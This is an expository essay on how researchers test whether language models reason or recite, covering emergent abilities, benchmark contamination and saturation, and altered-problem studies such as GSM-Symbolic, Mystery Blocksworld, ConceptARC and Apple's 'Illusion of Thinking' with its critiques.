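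Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the tokens are not independent, but their results matched their predictions well. They tested four sizes of GPT-3 on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Performance rose smoothly with size when they measured how far each answer was from the correct one, and with enough test questions even the smallest model did better than chance. They also looked at BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks on which other researchers had listed emergent abilities. More than 92% of the listed cases appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scoring rules, which required either an exact match with the target text or the highest probability on the correct option.

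One reply is that a smooth measure can improve for reasons unrelated to the ability. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) makes this point about the Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues used for multiple-choice questions. The score adds up the squared errors in a model's probabilities, so lower is better. On four-option questions where each option is correct equally often, a model that always puts all its probability on A averages 1.5, and a model that gives every option 25% averages 0.75. The second score is half the first, but neither model can tell a right answer from a wrong one. The paper finds that emergence still appears under continuous measures when models are compared by their error in predicting text instead of by their size. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also disputes that the jumps vanish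 under other measures, and gives modular arithmetic (arithmetic with remainders) as one case where they remain. Other scientists made a similar point to Quanta Magazine when the Stanford work came out.

This dispute seems to be more about forecasting than about reasoning. A model that gets 90% of long sums right can mostly do long sums, however gradually it learned to, and a smooth curve is equally consistent with recombination and with a general method. All-or-nothing scoring isn't arbitrary either, since a sum with one wrong digit is wrong.

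### Detecting contamination

A model whose training data included a test's questions may answer them from memory. Developers try to prevent this contamination by deleting training passages that share long runs of words with known tests, but this can miss paraphrases. Outsiders usually can't search the training data, so they need indirect methods. The most convincing is to write a new test that matches the old one and check whether models score lower on it.

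In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) built a new test to match GSM8K, a popular set of school word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. A typical problem asks how many pages James writes in a year if he sends a three-page letter to each of two friends twice a week. Paid annotators wrote 2,108 new problems without help from language models. Other annotators solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded problems where the answers disagreed. The team then made further checks and matched the size of the answers to those in GSM8K, which left 1,205 problems. They called the new test GSM1k and did not publish it.

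The comparison depends on how closely the new problems match the old ones, so the team tested that too. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected by chance. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems and 4.1 old ones. Two language models that predate GSM8K did about equally well on both sets.

Some newer models did worse on the new problems, by up to 8 percentage points. The gap appeared across nearly all sizes of the Phi and Mistral models, while the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no gap. It tended to be larger in models that assigned a high probability to the exact wording of the old questions, as one would expect if they had partly memorised them, though the correlation was moderate (a squared rank correlation of 0.36). Phi-2, a small model, scored 6 points lower on the new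 problems but still solved more than half of them, even though it could not have memorised them. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap. The company probably did not clean the data for that model alone, so Zhang and colleagues lean towards thinking that stronger models learn to solve such problems even if they have also seen the test.

Some other estimates of contamination are much larger. *DCR* (2025) gives each model a contamination score between 0 and 100% and reduces its accuracy by that percentage. Qwen2.5-7B, a small Chinese model, scored 59.5% on GSM8K with a contamination score of 36.1%, so its adjusted accuracy is 59.5 × (1 − 0.361), or 38.0%. But this assumes that the model would have got 36.1% of its correct answers wrong without the contamination. GSM1k measures the loss directly, so it is better evidence.

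GSM1k can detect contamination by a test's questions but not contamination by the task, a distinction Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) draw in *Measuring AI Reasoning*. Someone who has seen three problems of a certain kind may have to reason through the fourth, but someone who has seen ten thousand may need little more than a practised pattern for the next. New problems of the same kind can't separate these cases, which is why other researchers alter the problems themselves, as in GSM-Symbolic.

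### From school problems to research mathematics

As models mastered one test, researchers wrote harder ones:

| Test | Content | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (2021) | School competition problems | About 7% (2021) | 95% (o1, September 2024) |
| GPQA Diamond (2023) | Graduate-level science, multiple choice | 39% (GPT-4, 2023) | 92% (Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025) |
| FrontierMath (2024) | Advanced and research-level mathematics | Under 2% (November 2024) | 98% on the hardest tier (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
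| Humanity's Last Exam (2025) | Specialist questions from many fields | About 9% (January 2025) | 38% (Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025) |
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Puzzles with coloured grids | 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 88% (o3 preview, December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | Small interactive games | Under 1% (March 2026) | 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

GPQA is a set of questions designed so that a web search would not answer them. Specialists got 65% right, while skilled people from other fields got 34% with unlimited use of the web. Guessing would give 25%. By 2024, o1 scored higher than the specialists OpenAI had recruited for comparison.

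François Chollet designed the ARC tests to reward working out new rules more than recalling stored knowledge. Each puzzle in the original version shows a few grids before and after a transformation, which the solver has to apply to a new grid. Success on one version has not guaranteed success on the next. The o3 model that OpenAI released in April 2025 solved about half of the first set and under 3% of ARC-AGI-2, which uses the same format with harder rules. ARC-AGI-3 consists of games without instructions, so a model has to discover the aim of each one by acting. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* calls the test saturated, meaning scores are too close to the maximum to distinguish better models. A high score does not show whether a model found the rule the designer intended, a question the ConceptARC study examined for the grid puzzles.

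FrontierMath comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI. Mathematicians wrote its problems, and a typical one would take a researcher in the field several hours. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a model can run Python code and use up to a million tokens before it submits a short program that returns the answer. Only the answer is graded, with no partial credit. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier, which has 43 problems, so it missed about one. Epoch developed the test with funding from OpenAI, which has exclusive access to some of the problems. That would be a serious reason to doubt the result if FrontierMath were the only evidence, but OpenAI's models have also solved previously unsolved problems.

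The International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students, sets six new problems each year, so the answers cannot have leaked beforehand, and it requires full proofs, so graders can check the reasoning. In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model and a version of Google DeepMind's Gemini each solved five of the six problems, scoring 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for a gold medal. Both worked in ordinary language and within the contestants' time limit of two four-and-a-half-hour sessions. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's systems had reached silver-medal level, but only after people had translated the problems into a formal language, and one solution took three days.

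The Olympiad's graders marked Google's solutions, while OpenAI hired three former medallists to mark its solutions. Neither model was available to the public at the time. MathArena, a project at ETH Zurich that tests models on fresh contest problems, gave the same problems to public models, and the best got about 31% of the points, too few for a bronze medal. The gold medals were strong evidence that language models could find proofs for problems they had not seen. They were weaker evidence about research ability, because Olympiad problems draw on familiar techniques, while in research the right technique may not exist yet.

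Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. It estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model, which allows comparisons between models that took different tests. Scores on the index are not percentages. On 11 November 2026, *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch's newsletter, put Claude Fable 5.2 at a record 174, five points above GPT-6 Astra. Six days later, Epoch reported that GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied Claude Fable 5.2.

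An overall score also hides differences between fields. Lee's earlier breakdown, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, put GPT-6 Astra at 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Fable 5.1 led in software engineering, 167 to 164, while Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics.

### Why tests wear out

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of programming. It consists of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. The model writes a fix, and a program checks it by running the project's own tests. OpenAI helped create this version in 2024 by paying programmers to remove unfair tasks. In February 2026 the company said that the test had lost its value. According to Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the project tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

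These two faults are worse in combination. Suppose a project test requires a function name that the task never mentions. A model that has memorized the original fix passes, while a good programmer who chooses another name fails. Among models that already solve nearly all the fair tasks, a higher score may then reflect better memory. Some newer tests are designed to avoid this problem. FrontierCode, for example, grades whether a project's maintainers would accept the change.

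Choosing test questions that models get wrong can raise the share with wrong answer keys. Humanity's Last Exam consists mostly of questions that the leading models of the time had got wrong. Suppose 5 out of every 100 submitted questions have a wrong key, and the models can answer 80% of the other 95. The filter removes 76 good questions and keeps 19, along with all 5 bad ones, so about a fifth of the remaining questions have wrong keys. Something like this may have happened, since FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimated in July 2025 that published research contradicted about 29% of the exam's answers in chemistry and biology.

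Even FrontierMath, which experts had vetted, contained many errors. In May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, Epoch released a corrected version in June, having changed 135 problems and removed 12, which together made up 42% of the test. Models had presumably lost points for correct answers before then, so the older scores probably understated what they could do.

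Test designers can avoid saturation by using questions that nobody can answer yet. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes 68 significant problems associated with Paul Erdős, all open in August 2026. An AI system has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean within a fixed budget. No answer key exists that could leak or contain errors, but a mistake in translating a problem into Lean could make it easier than the original.

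### What a high score shows

A test can be named after an ability that it doesn't require. Nwadike and colleagues give an example from a test of common sense, in which Sammy wants to go where the people are and the options include "populated areas", "the desert" and "race track". A model can find the answer just by associating "people" with "populated". They define reasoning as a search through intermediate steps, in which each step and the decision to stop depend on what came before, and they argue that a correct final answer is poor evidence of it. That is certainly true of Sammy's question. The argument is less convincing for FrontierMath, where the answer is often a large number or a complicated expression that a lucky association is unlikely to produce, although a model can sometimes spot a pattern in small cases and skip the proof.

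Exams written for people raise a different problem. The bar exam tests only some of what lawyers do, and it works as a licensing exam partly because people who can pass it usually have other skills it doesn't test, such as following a long conversation with a client. Nobody had shown that a language model that can pass the exam also has those skills. Martínez also points out that people take the exam without books, while GPT-4 had been trained on an enormous amount of text.

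The best way to check a benchmark is to compare its results with performance on new problems. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, gives AI systems research problems that have known solutions of at most 12 pages, and experts grade the proofs. In its third round, which First Proof (2026) reported in October, GPT-6 Astra solved 7 of 10 problems for $36. ProofCouncil, a system built by an academic team around the same model, solved 9 for $1,888. So the near-perfect score on FrontierMath did reflect an ability to do unfamiliar mathematics, though it overstated how reliable that ability is. The writing was weaker than the mathematics, and the graders found adequate citations in only 4 of Astra's 10 solutions.

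The same round included a system built on Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. In May, Epoch had estimated from general benchmarks that such models were about four months behind the leading ones. All of the Kimi system's submissions contained major errors, and the graders thought it generally less capable than the best model of December 2025. The result suggests that models with similar benchmark scores can perform very differently on new research problems, though ten problems are a small sample and the software around each model differed.

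There is a similar gap in ordinary work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

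## Familiar problems with small changes

An altered-problem test changes a familiar problem slightly and checks whether a model's answer changes as it should. In a standard psychology test, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and has to guess what is inside. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that Sam would expect chocolate. In 2023 Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, made the bag in the story transparent. Sam could now see the popcorn, but the model still answered chocolate.

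A solver that worked out the first answer from what Sam knows should also get the second right, while one that recognised the story will probably repeat its usual ending. But a lower score on the altered version is good evidence of recall only if that version is clearly worded and no harder than the original. It also helps to know how the same change affects people's scores. Most disputes about these tests have been over whether they meet those conditions.

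### Arithmetic in base 9

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues took 11 tasks that language models did well and changed a rule in each. They swapped the knights and bishops in chess, for example, and invented a version of Python that numbers the items in a list from 1 instead of 0. They also asked for sums in base 9. Anyone who understands carrying has to change only one number in the method to do these, because a column carries at nine instead of ten. To add 27 and 35 in base 9, one adds 7 and 5 to get twelve, which is one nine and three left over, so one writes 3 and carries 1, which gives 63.

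GPT-4, prompted to think step by step, got 98% of two-digit sums right in base 10 and 39% in base 9. It had mostly understood the instruction, since it could name the next number in base 9 in 90% of cases. Its accuracy at predicting a program's output fell from 74% to 25% under a different numbering scheme. Its accuracy on logic problems fell less, from 99% to 83%, when the premises contradicted common sense.

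Unfamiliarity seems to explain GPT-4's trouble with base 9 better than the length of the sums does. Sums run to slightly more digits in both base 8 and base 9 than in base 10, but programmers use base 8 and hardly anyone uses base 9. GPT-4 got 60% of base-8 sums right. With a single worked example it got 97%, compared with 48% in base 9. With 16 worked examples it reached 88% in base 9, which a model that could only recite base-10 sums could not have done. Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and reciting can coexist in one model.

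GPT-4 was not trained to use a chain of thought. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested two small models trained by reinforcement learning on problems with rules that contradict known facts. The 7-billion-weight model's score fell from 74.8% to 41.2%, and the smaller model's fell from 64.2% to 36.0%. So reinforcement learning alone does not remove the problem, at least in small models. The gap should now be much easier to close in arithmetic, because a current model can write out every carry or run a short program.

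### Answers that are likely as text

In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues predicted such failures from what the models are trained to do. They argued that a system trained to predict text would do better on common tasks and when the right answer is probable text, even if neither ought to matter.

One of their tasks was to decode a cipher that moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Moving 13 places turns "cat" into "png", and moving 13 more turns it back. The method is the same whatever the message, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and only 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. Another task was to multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. GPT-4 got a third of these right. When the researchers changed the numbers to 7/5 and 31, it got none right.

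They repeated the work in 2024 with o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's first reasoning model. It did far better overall and was much less sensitive to how common a task was. On the cipher, though, its accuracy still ranged from 92% for the most likely answers to 47% for the least likely, and it used more tokens on the unlikely ones. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that o1 only recited, because it decoded nearly half of the messages with the least likely answers. The view that it simply carried out the procedure is equally hard to defend, because likely wording may help people read bad handwriting but is little help to someone shifting letters along an alphabet with pencil and paper.

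### The kiwi question

The best-known altered-problem test came from a team mostly at Apple. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 questions from the school test GSM8K into templates and produced 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. They made harder versions by adding conditions, such as a discount on a phone bill above $10. In a further set, they added a clause that sounds relevant but makes no difference to the answer:

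Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks double the number he picked on Friday, but five of them are a bit smaller than average. How many kiwis does he have?

Small kiwis are still kiwis, so the answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Both o1-mini, a small reasoning model, and Llama3-8B, a small model from Meta, subtracted the five and answered 185. These are the scores, in per cent, for four of the 25 models:

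| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two added conditions | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85 | 81 | 38 | 18 |
| Gemma2-27b | 92 | 88 | 63 | 30 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 95 | 88 | 63 |
| o1-preview | 96 | 93 | 94 | 77 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models could not reason logically and instead tried to reproduce solution steps from their training data. The small drops in the second column are weak evidence for this, because at an accuracy of 90%, chance alone typically moves a score on 100 questions by about 3 points. In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025), Desi Ivanova and two co-authors objected to the Apple team's statistics, and the team conceded that the drops would not be significant under the critics' assumptions.

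Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models and found a significant drop in only eight. The new questions contained larger numbers than the old ones, and adjusting for this removed the effect in four of the eight. One of the eight, Phi-2, showed no significant drop when it wrote a short program to do the arithmetic, so it had probably set the problems up correctly and then miscalculated. Długosz and colleagues thought that learned patterns were the only remaining explanation for two models. They did not retest the questions with irrelevant clauses, where the drops were much too large to be noise.

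*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) retested them in March with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its own questions with irrelevant clauses, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for 945 questions. The drop in accuracy was almost the same as in 2024. GPT-5.5 then classified only 117 of the clauses as irrelevant. The drop on those questions was at most 2 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero.

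A typical clause that passed, in a question about a later total, mentioned that Luis had taken three unpaid days off in February. One that failed gave last month's sale price for an item whose current price the question also stated. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* argues that the models sensibly assumed the extra information was there for a reason, since people seldom mention that five kiwis are small unless it matters.

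This explains much of the original result, but perhaps not all of it. Clauses that one language model identifies as irrelevant tend to be easy for other models to ignore, so the filter may have kept the easier cases. But the drop also vanished when Claude Opus 4.6 did the sorting and kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%. Some of the 2024 answers were also clearly wrong. One question gave the prices Liam "now" has to pay, $291 in all, and mentioned that prices had been 10% lower last year. o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90.

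By March 2026, it seems that clearly irrelevant information no longer made these models' performance collapse. They still tended to use a number of doubtful relevance rather than ignore it or ask about it. That makes sense on school worksheets, where nearly every number matters, but it could do harm in real accounts.

### None of the other answers

Changing names and numbers works only for problems that contain them. To test general knowledge, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (*On the Limits of LLM Reasoning*, 2026) replaced the right option in multiple-choice questions with "None of the other answers", making that the correct choice. A model can no longer pick out the original answer by associating it with the question, and has to rule out every other option.

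All 16 models in the preprint *None of the Others* (2025) did worse, losing between 10% and 93% of their original accuracy. On MMLU, a public test covering 57 subjects, GPT-3.5 fell from 66% to 9%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 40%, GPT-4o from 84% to 58% and the reasoning model o3-mini from 89% to 65%. A version of DeepSeek's R1 with 70 billion weights had the smallest relative loss, from 72% to 60%. The losses were somewhat smaller on Spanish university entrance questions that had never been public, which suggests that contamination accounted for part of the effect.

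A lack of reasoning does not explain the score of 9%, because random guessing among four options would give 25%. GPT-3.5 must have been avoiding the new option. Sánchez Salido and colleagues think the models had probably learned that "none of the others" is seldom correct in exams. The test therefore combines two effects, a failure to check the options and a habit learned from real exams, and it is unclear how much each contributes. The researchers did not give the altered questions to people, who have taken the same kind of exam and may have the same habit.

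They also concluded in the preprint that language models "remain far from true reasoning". This goes further than the evidence, since the models whose performance dropped least were mostly the newest and those trained to reason. Although the journal version came out in January 2026, the newest models it tested dated from early 2025, so its results show a trend but don't establish how well the models of late 2026 would do.

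### Analogies in a scrambled alphabet

In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2023), Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or beat university students on most of their analogy tasks. They used number grids, short stories and letter puzzles like this one: if "i j k" changes to "i j l", what should "r s t" change to? Most people answer "r s u".

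Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell repeated the letter puzzles in 2024 with altered alphabets. If "b" and "u" change places, the alphabet runs "a u c d" and later "r s t b v", and the answer to the same puzzle becomes "r s b". People remained accurate when Lewis and Mitchell scrambled the alphabet or replaced the letters with symbols, but GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 got worse.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied that the altered puzzles also require counting positions in an unfamiliar list, which the models were known to do badly. When they let GPT-4 write and run code, it solved the altered puzzles about as well as people did. Lewis and Mitchell had already checked that the models could usually name the next letter in a new alphabet, but this only partly answers the objection, because finding one next letter is easier than keeping track of several positions while working out the rule.

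The reply shows that GPT-4 could find the rule, because running code would not have helped without it, but it does not show that the rule was robust. In a second study, Lewis and Mitchell moved the blank in the number grids out of the bottom right corner, which requires no new arithmetic or counting through an alphabet. The GPT models did much worse, while people did about as well as before. On the story analogies, the order of the answer options affected the models but not the people.

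All of these models came before o1. Millière and Buckner, reviewing later work, report that the best models now match people on analogies, both with abstract symbols and with meaningful words. Webb and his co-authors seem to have been right that the models had this ability, though in 2023 and 2024 it was much less reliable than their first paper suggested.

### Right answers from an unintended rule

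A solver can also reach the right answer by a rule the puzzle's designer didn't intend. Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute built ConceptARC in 2023 to look for this. It contains grid puzzles like those of ARC, grouped by ideas such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". A solver who understands "inside" should solve most of the puzzles in that group. People solved about 90% of the puzzles overall and GPT-4 about a third.

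By 2025 the gap in accuracy had closed for the best reasoning models, if they received the grids as text. In *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025), Claas Beger, Mitchell and colleagues therefore asked the models to state the rule as well as draw the answer. Suppose that in every example only the largest shape is kept, and it happens to be red. The rule "keep the red shape" fits all the examples, and it gives the right answer if the largest shape in the test grid is red too. The researchers found that the models' rules relied on such surface features much more often than people's did, even when the answers were correct.

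When the models received the puzzles as images, their accuracy fell sharply, but they often stated the intended rule and then failed to apply it to the grid. Judging the models by accuracy alone would therefore overestimate their ability on text and underestimate it on images.

"Keep the red shape" fits the evidence given, and calling it a shortcut assumes that people are right to prefer size over colour. The stated rule may also differ from what the network computed. Still, someone who wants a model to apply a lesson to new cases needs it to choose the rule that people would choose. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 is better evidence of general rules than a correct grid is, because a player with the wrong idea of a game usually finds out a few moves later.

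### People's mistakes

Defenders of the models reply that people fail altered problems too. In Peter Wason's selection task from the 1960s, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and people must choose which cards to turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most people choose A and 4. The right choice is A and 7, since a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule and nothing behind the 4 could. The task becomes much easier when the cards show drinks and ages and the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 18, though the logic is the same.

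The 2024 study by Lampinen and colleagues, which found that language models share people's bias towards believable conclusions, also included this task. Like people, the models did better when the content was realistic. Millière and Buckner report that the models were also less confident on the problems that took people longer.

Such parallels are a good answer to anyone who treats a single drop in accuracy as proof that a model only recites. Schoolchildren make a version of the kiwi mistake. When French researchers around 1980 told pupils that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was, most of them added the numbers. This answer fails for the scrambled alphabets and the moved blank, because people took those same tests and coped. There is no human comparison for base 9, where Wu and colleagues only assumed that people would manage with enough time. That seems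 likely for anyone who remembers how carrying works.

Similar errors can also have different causes. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, a survey by Song, Han and Goodman (2026), traces the models' biases to several sources, including human errors in the training text and the preferences of the people who rate answers. Some failures in the survey are much stronger in models than in people. For example, when a passage updates a value several times, the earlier values interfere far more with a model's recall of the latest one than with a person's. The survey also reports that GPT-4o and o1-mini could pass many standard tests about other people's beliefs, but small changes like the ones Ullman made could still easily make them fail.

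Such surveys are more useful as lists of things to retest than as descriptions of current models. They collect failures from several generations of models, and researchers keep citing old examples after the models that produced them have been replaced. For example, Millière and Buckner wrote in 2026 that models which solve advanced mathematics can still fail on variations of the question whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. The study they cite is from 2023, before reasoning models existed.

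## Puzzles made longer and harder

A researcher can keep a familiar problem's rule and make the problem longer, with more digits to multiply or more blocks to stack. The longer version needs no new idea, so a solver with a general method should need only more time and care. A program can check every step and generate fresh cases, which makes contamination less of a worry than with published tests. Failures are hard to interpret, though, because even a solver with the right method sometimes makes mistakes, and a longer problem gives it more chances to make them.

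### Small errors over many steps

The formula for answers that count only if every token is right also applies to long problems. If a model gets each step right with probability p, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. An accuracy of 99% per step gives 37% over 100 steps, while 99.9% gives 90%. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued along these lines in a 2023 debate, with a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". (Autoregressive models write one token after another.)

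*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) draws the opposite lesson from the same formula. A model with accuracy p on each step has an even chance of completing ln 0.5 / ln p steps, which is 69 steps at 99% accuracy, 693 at 99.9% and about 6,900 at 99.99%. A model that gains less than one percentage point on a short test may therefore be able to complete tasks ten times as long.

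Both versions assume that the model never corrects itself, but a model can notice and repair errors in its chain of thought. If it has an error rate of 1% per step and repairs nine errors out of ten, its effective rate is 0.1%, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. The formula is therefore a useful baseline, but it doesn't prove that models can't solve long problems.

### Multiplication with more digits

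A child who has learned long multiplication can apply it to numbers of any length, given enough paper. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tested whether language models had learned it this way. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time, and its accuracy fell towards zero as the numbers grew.

To test whether the models just needed more examples, the team trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It then solved almost all new problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones. The same happened when the training examples included every intermediate step. Training far beyond the point where accuracy levelled off, which cost $50,000 for one version, made no difference.

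Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models match fragments of a calculation to fragments seen in training and join them. Some parts of an answer are even easier to get right. A number ending in 7 times a number ending in 6 always ends in 2, so a model can produce the last digit without multiplying the full numbers. The team confirmed that models learn such patterns.

This is good evidence of recombination in GPT-3. It is much weaker evidence for the paper's broader suggestion that transformers may be inherently limited on such tasks. GPT-3 learned by imitating worked examples, not by reinforcement learning on its own attempts, and the theorems on written steps show that a transformer can in principle carry out such procedures.

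### Stacking blocks under other names

Kambhampati's group built *PlanBench* (2022) to test whether language models can plan. In its best-known task, Blocksworld, a model has to list the moves that turn one arrangement of blocks into another, moving one block at a time. Mystery Blocksworld keeps the same rules but replaces the names of the actions and conditions with unrelated words, so that "pick up" becomes "attack". Anyone reasoning from the stated rules alone could ignore the change.

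Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, gave both versions to a range of models, using 600 problems with three to five blocks. For o1-preview they added a version with random strings instead of words, in case the first disguise had leaked into its training data. These are the percentages solved without a worked example:

| Model | Ordinary words | Misleading words | Random strings |
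|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35 | 0.2 | – |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 63 | 0.8 | – |
| o1-preview | 98 | 53 | 37 |

GPT-4 solved only 10% of the disguised problems when the prompt explained how to translate them back. It could translate text and solve a third of the ordinary problems, but it mostly failed to combine the two abilities.

The results for o1-preview were better but uneven. It solved 24% of 110 larger problems, which were written in ordinary words and needed at least 20 moves each. When the goal was impossible, it recognised this in 27% of cases and produced a full, necessarily wrong plan in 54%. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved all 600 of the original problems in about a quarter of a second each. Valmeekam and colleagues nevertheless wrote that o1 seemed to be an "approximate reasoner", unlike the approximate retrievers before it. That view is more generous than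 the hypothesis Kambhampati defends now.

Later models have largely closed the gap. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash, one of Google's smaller models, solved an average of 97% of problems on four PlanBench datasets, including Mystery Blocksworld. Its scores varied little across the four, so the disguise no longer mattered much. GPT-5.4 did much worse on its own than with added planning software, so progress has not been uniform.

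Mystery Blocksworld has been public since 2022, and newer models may have trained on it. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa 2025) avoids this problem by using new tasks based on the latest International Planning Competition. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360 tasks, the best conventional planner solved 234, and GPT-3.5 solved none. When all meaningful words were removed from the tasks, Gemini did worse but remained competitive with the best planners. If Valmeekam and colleagues were right that approximate retrieval alone could not solve planning generally and robustly, the newest models must be doing something more than that.

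### "The Illusion of Thinking"

The most widely discussed study of lengthened problems came from Apple in June 2025. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles whose size they could vary:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of n disks has to move from one peg to another, using a third peg as a resting place. Only one disk moves at a time, and a larger disk may never sit on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
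- In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers swap ends of a row with one empty square. They can only slide forward or jump over one checker of the other colour. This takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents share a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- Blocks World is a version of the stacking task in PlanBench.

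The team compared reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts: Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, and DeepSeek's R1 with V3. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt, and a simulator checked every move. On easy puzzles the ordinary models did as well or better and used fewer tokens. On puzzles of medium difficulty the reasoning models were more accurate, and on hard ones the accuracy of both kinds fell to around zero. The reasoning models wrote longer chains of thought as the puzzles grew, but near the size at which their accuracy collapsed they began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left.

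The team then put a solution algorithm in the prompt. Following a method should be much easier than finding one, but the models failed at about the same sizes as before. Oddly, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves with 10 disks but went wrong around the fourth move of a river crossing that takes only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches might face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

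The test with the supplied algorithm is weaker than it looks. The models probably already knew the textbook method for the Tower of Hanoi, so supplying it added little. Apple answered this objection by pointing to the same result on Checker Jumping, but the algorithm supplied there was a general search that tries every legal move and backs out of dead ends. Writing out such a search is laborious, so failing at it doesn't show that a model can't follow simple instructions.

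### Whether the models ran out of room

Critics objected within days that the models could not write out such long solutions, VentureBeat reported. This objection is easy to check for the Tower of Hanoi. The third column below uses the estimate of about ten tokens per move from *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025). The last column applies the compounding formula, assuming 99.9% accuracy per move.

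| Disks | Moves | Tokens needed | Chance of no error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 0.03% |

The critics were right that a limit of 64,000 tokens was too small for 13 disks or more, and Apple removed those cases from a revised version. But the models' accuracy collapsed at around 8 disks, where the list of moves takes up a small fraction of the limit, and the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50. Lawsen concedes that the models failed well before they reached the limit and suggests that they chose to cut their answers short. One model did write that it would stop "to avoid making this too long", but stopping early can explain only an incomplete list, not a wrong move.

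Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, objected that Apple had not compared its results with the errors expected from compounding alone. The complaint was fair, but compounding alone doesn't explain the results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with 5 disks, which fits an accuracy of about 99.9% per move. At that rate it should have solved 8 disks about three times in four, but its accuracy collapsed, so the error rate per move must have risen as the puzzle grew. Removing the randomness from R1's choice of tokens didn't help.

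*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the output limit explained the failures by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time. The model still began to fail at around 8 disks.

The objection about River Crossing was more damaging. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution, and Apple had marked the models wrong for not solving it. The revised version omits these cases and notes that most models were already failing with three pairs. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved crossings with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four, which take nearly 200 trips. It had the most trouble with five pairs and a boat that holds three.

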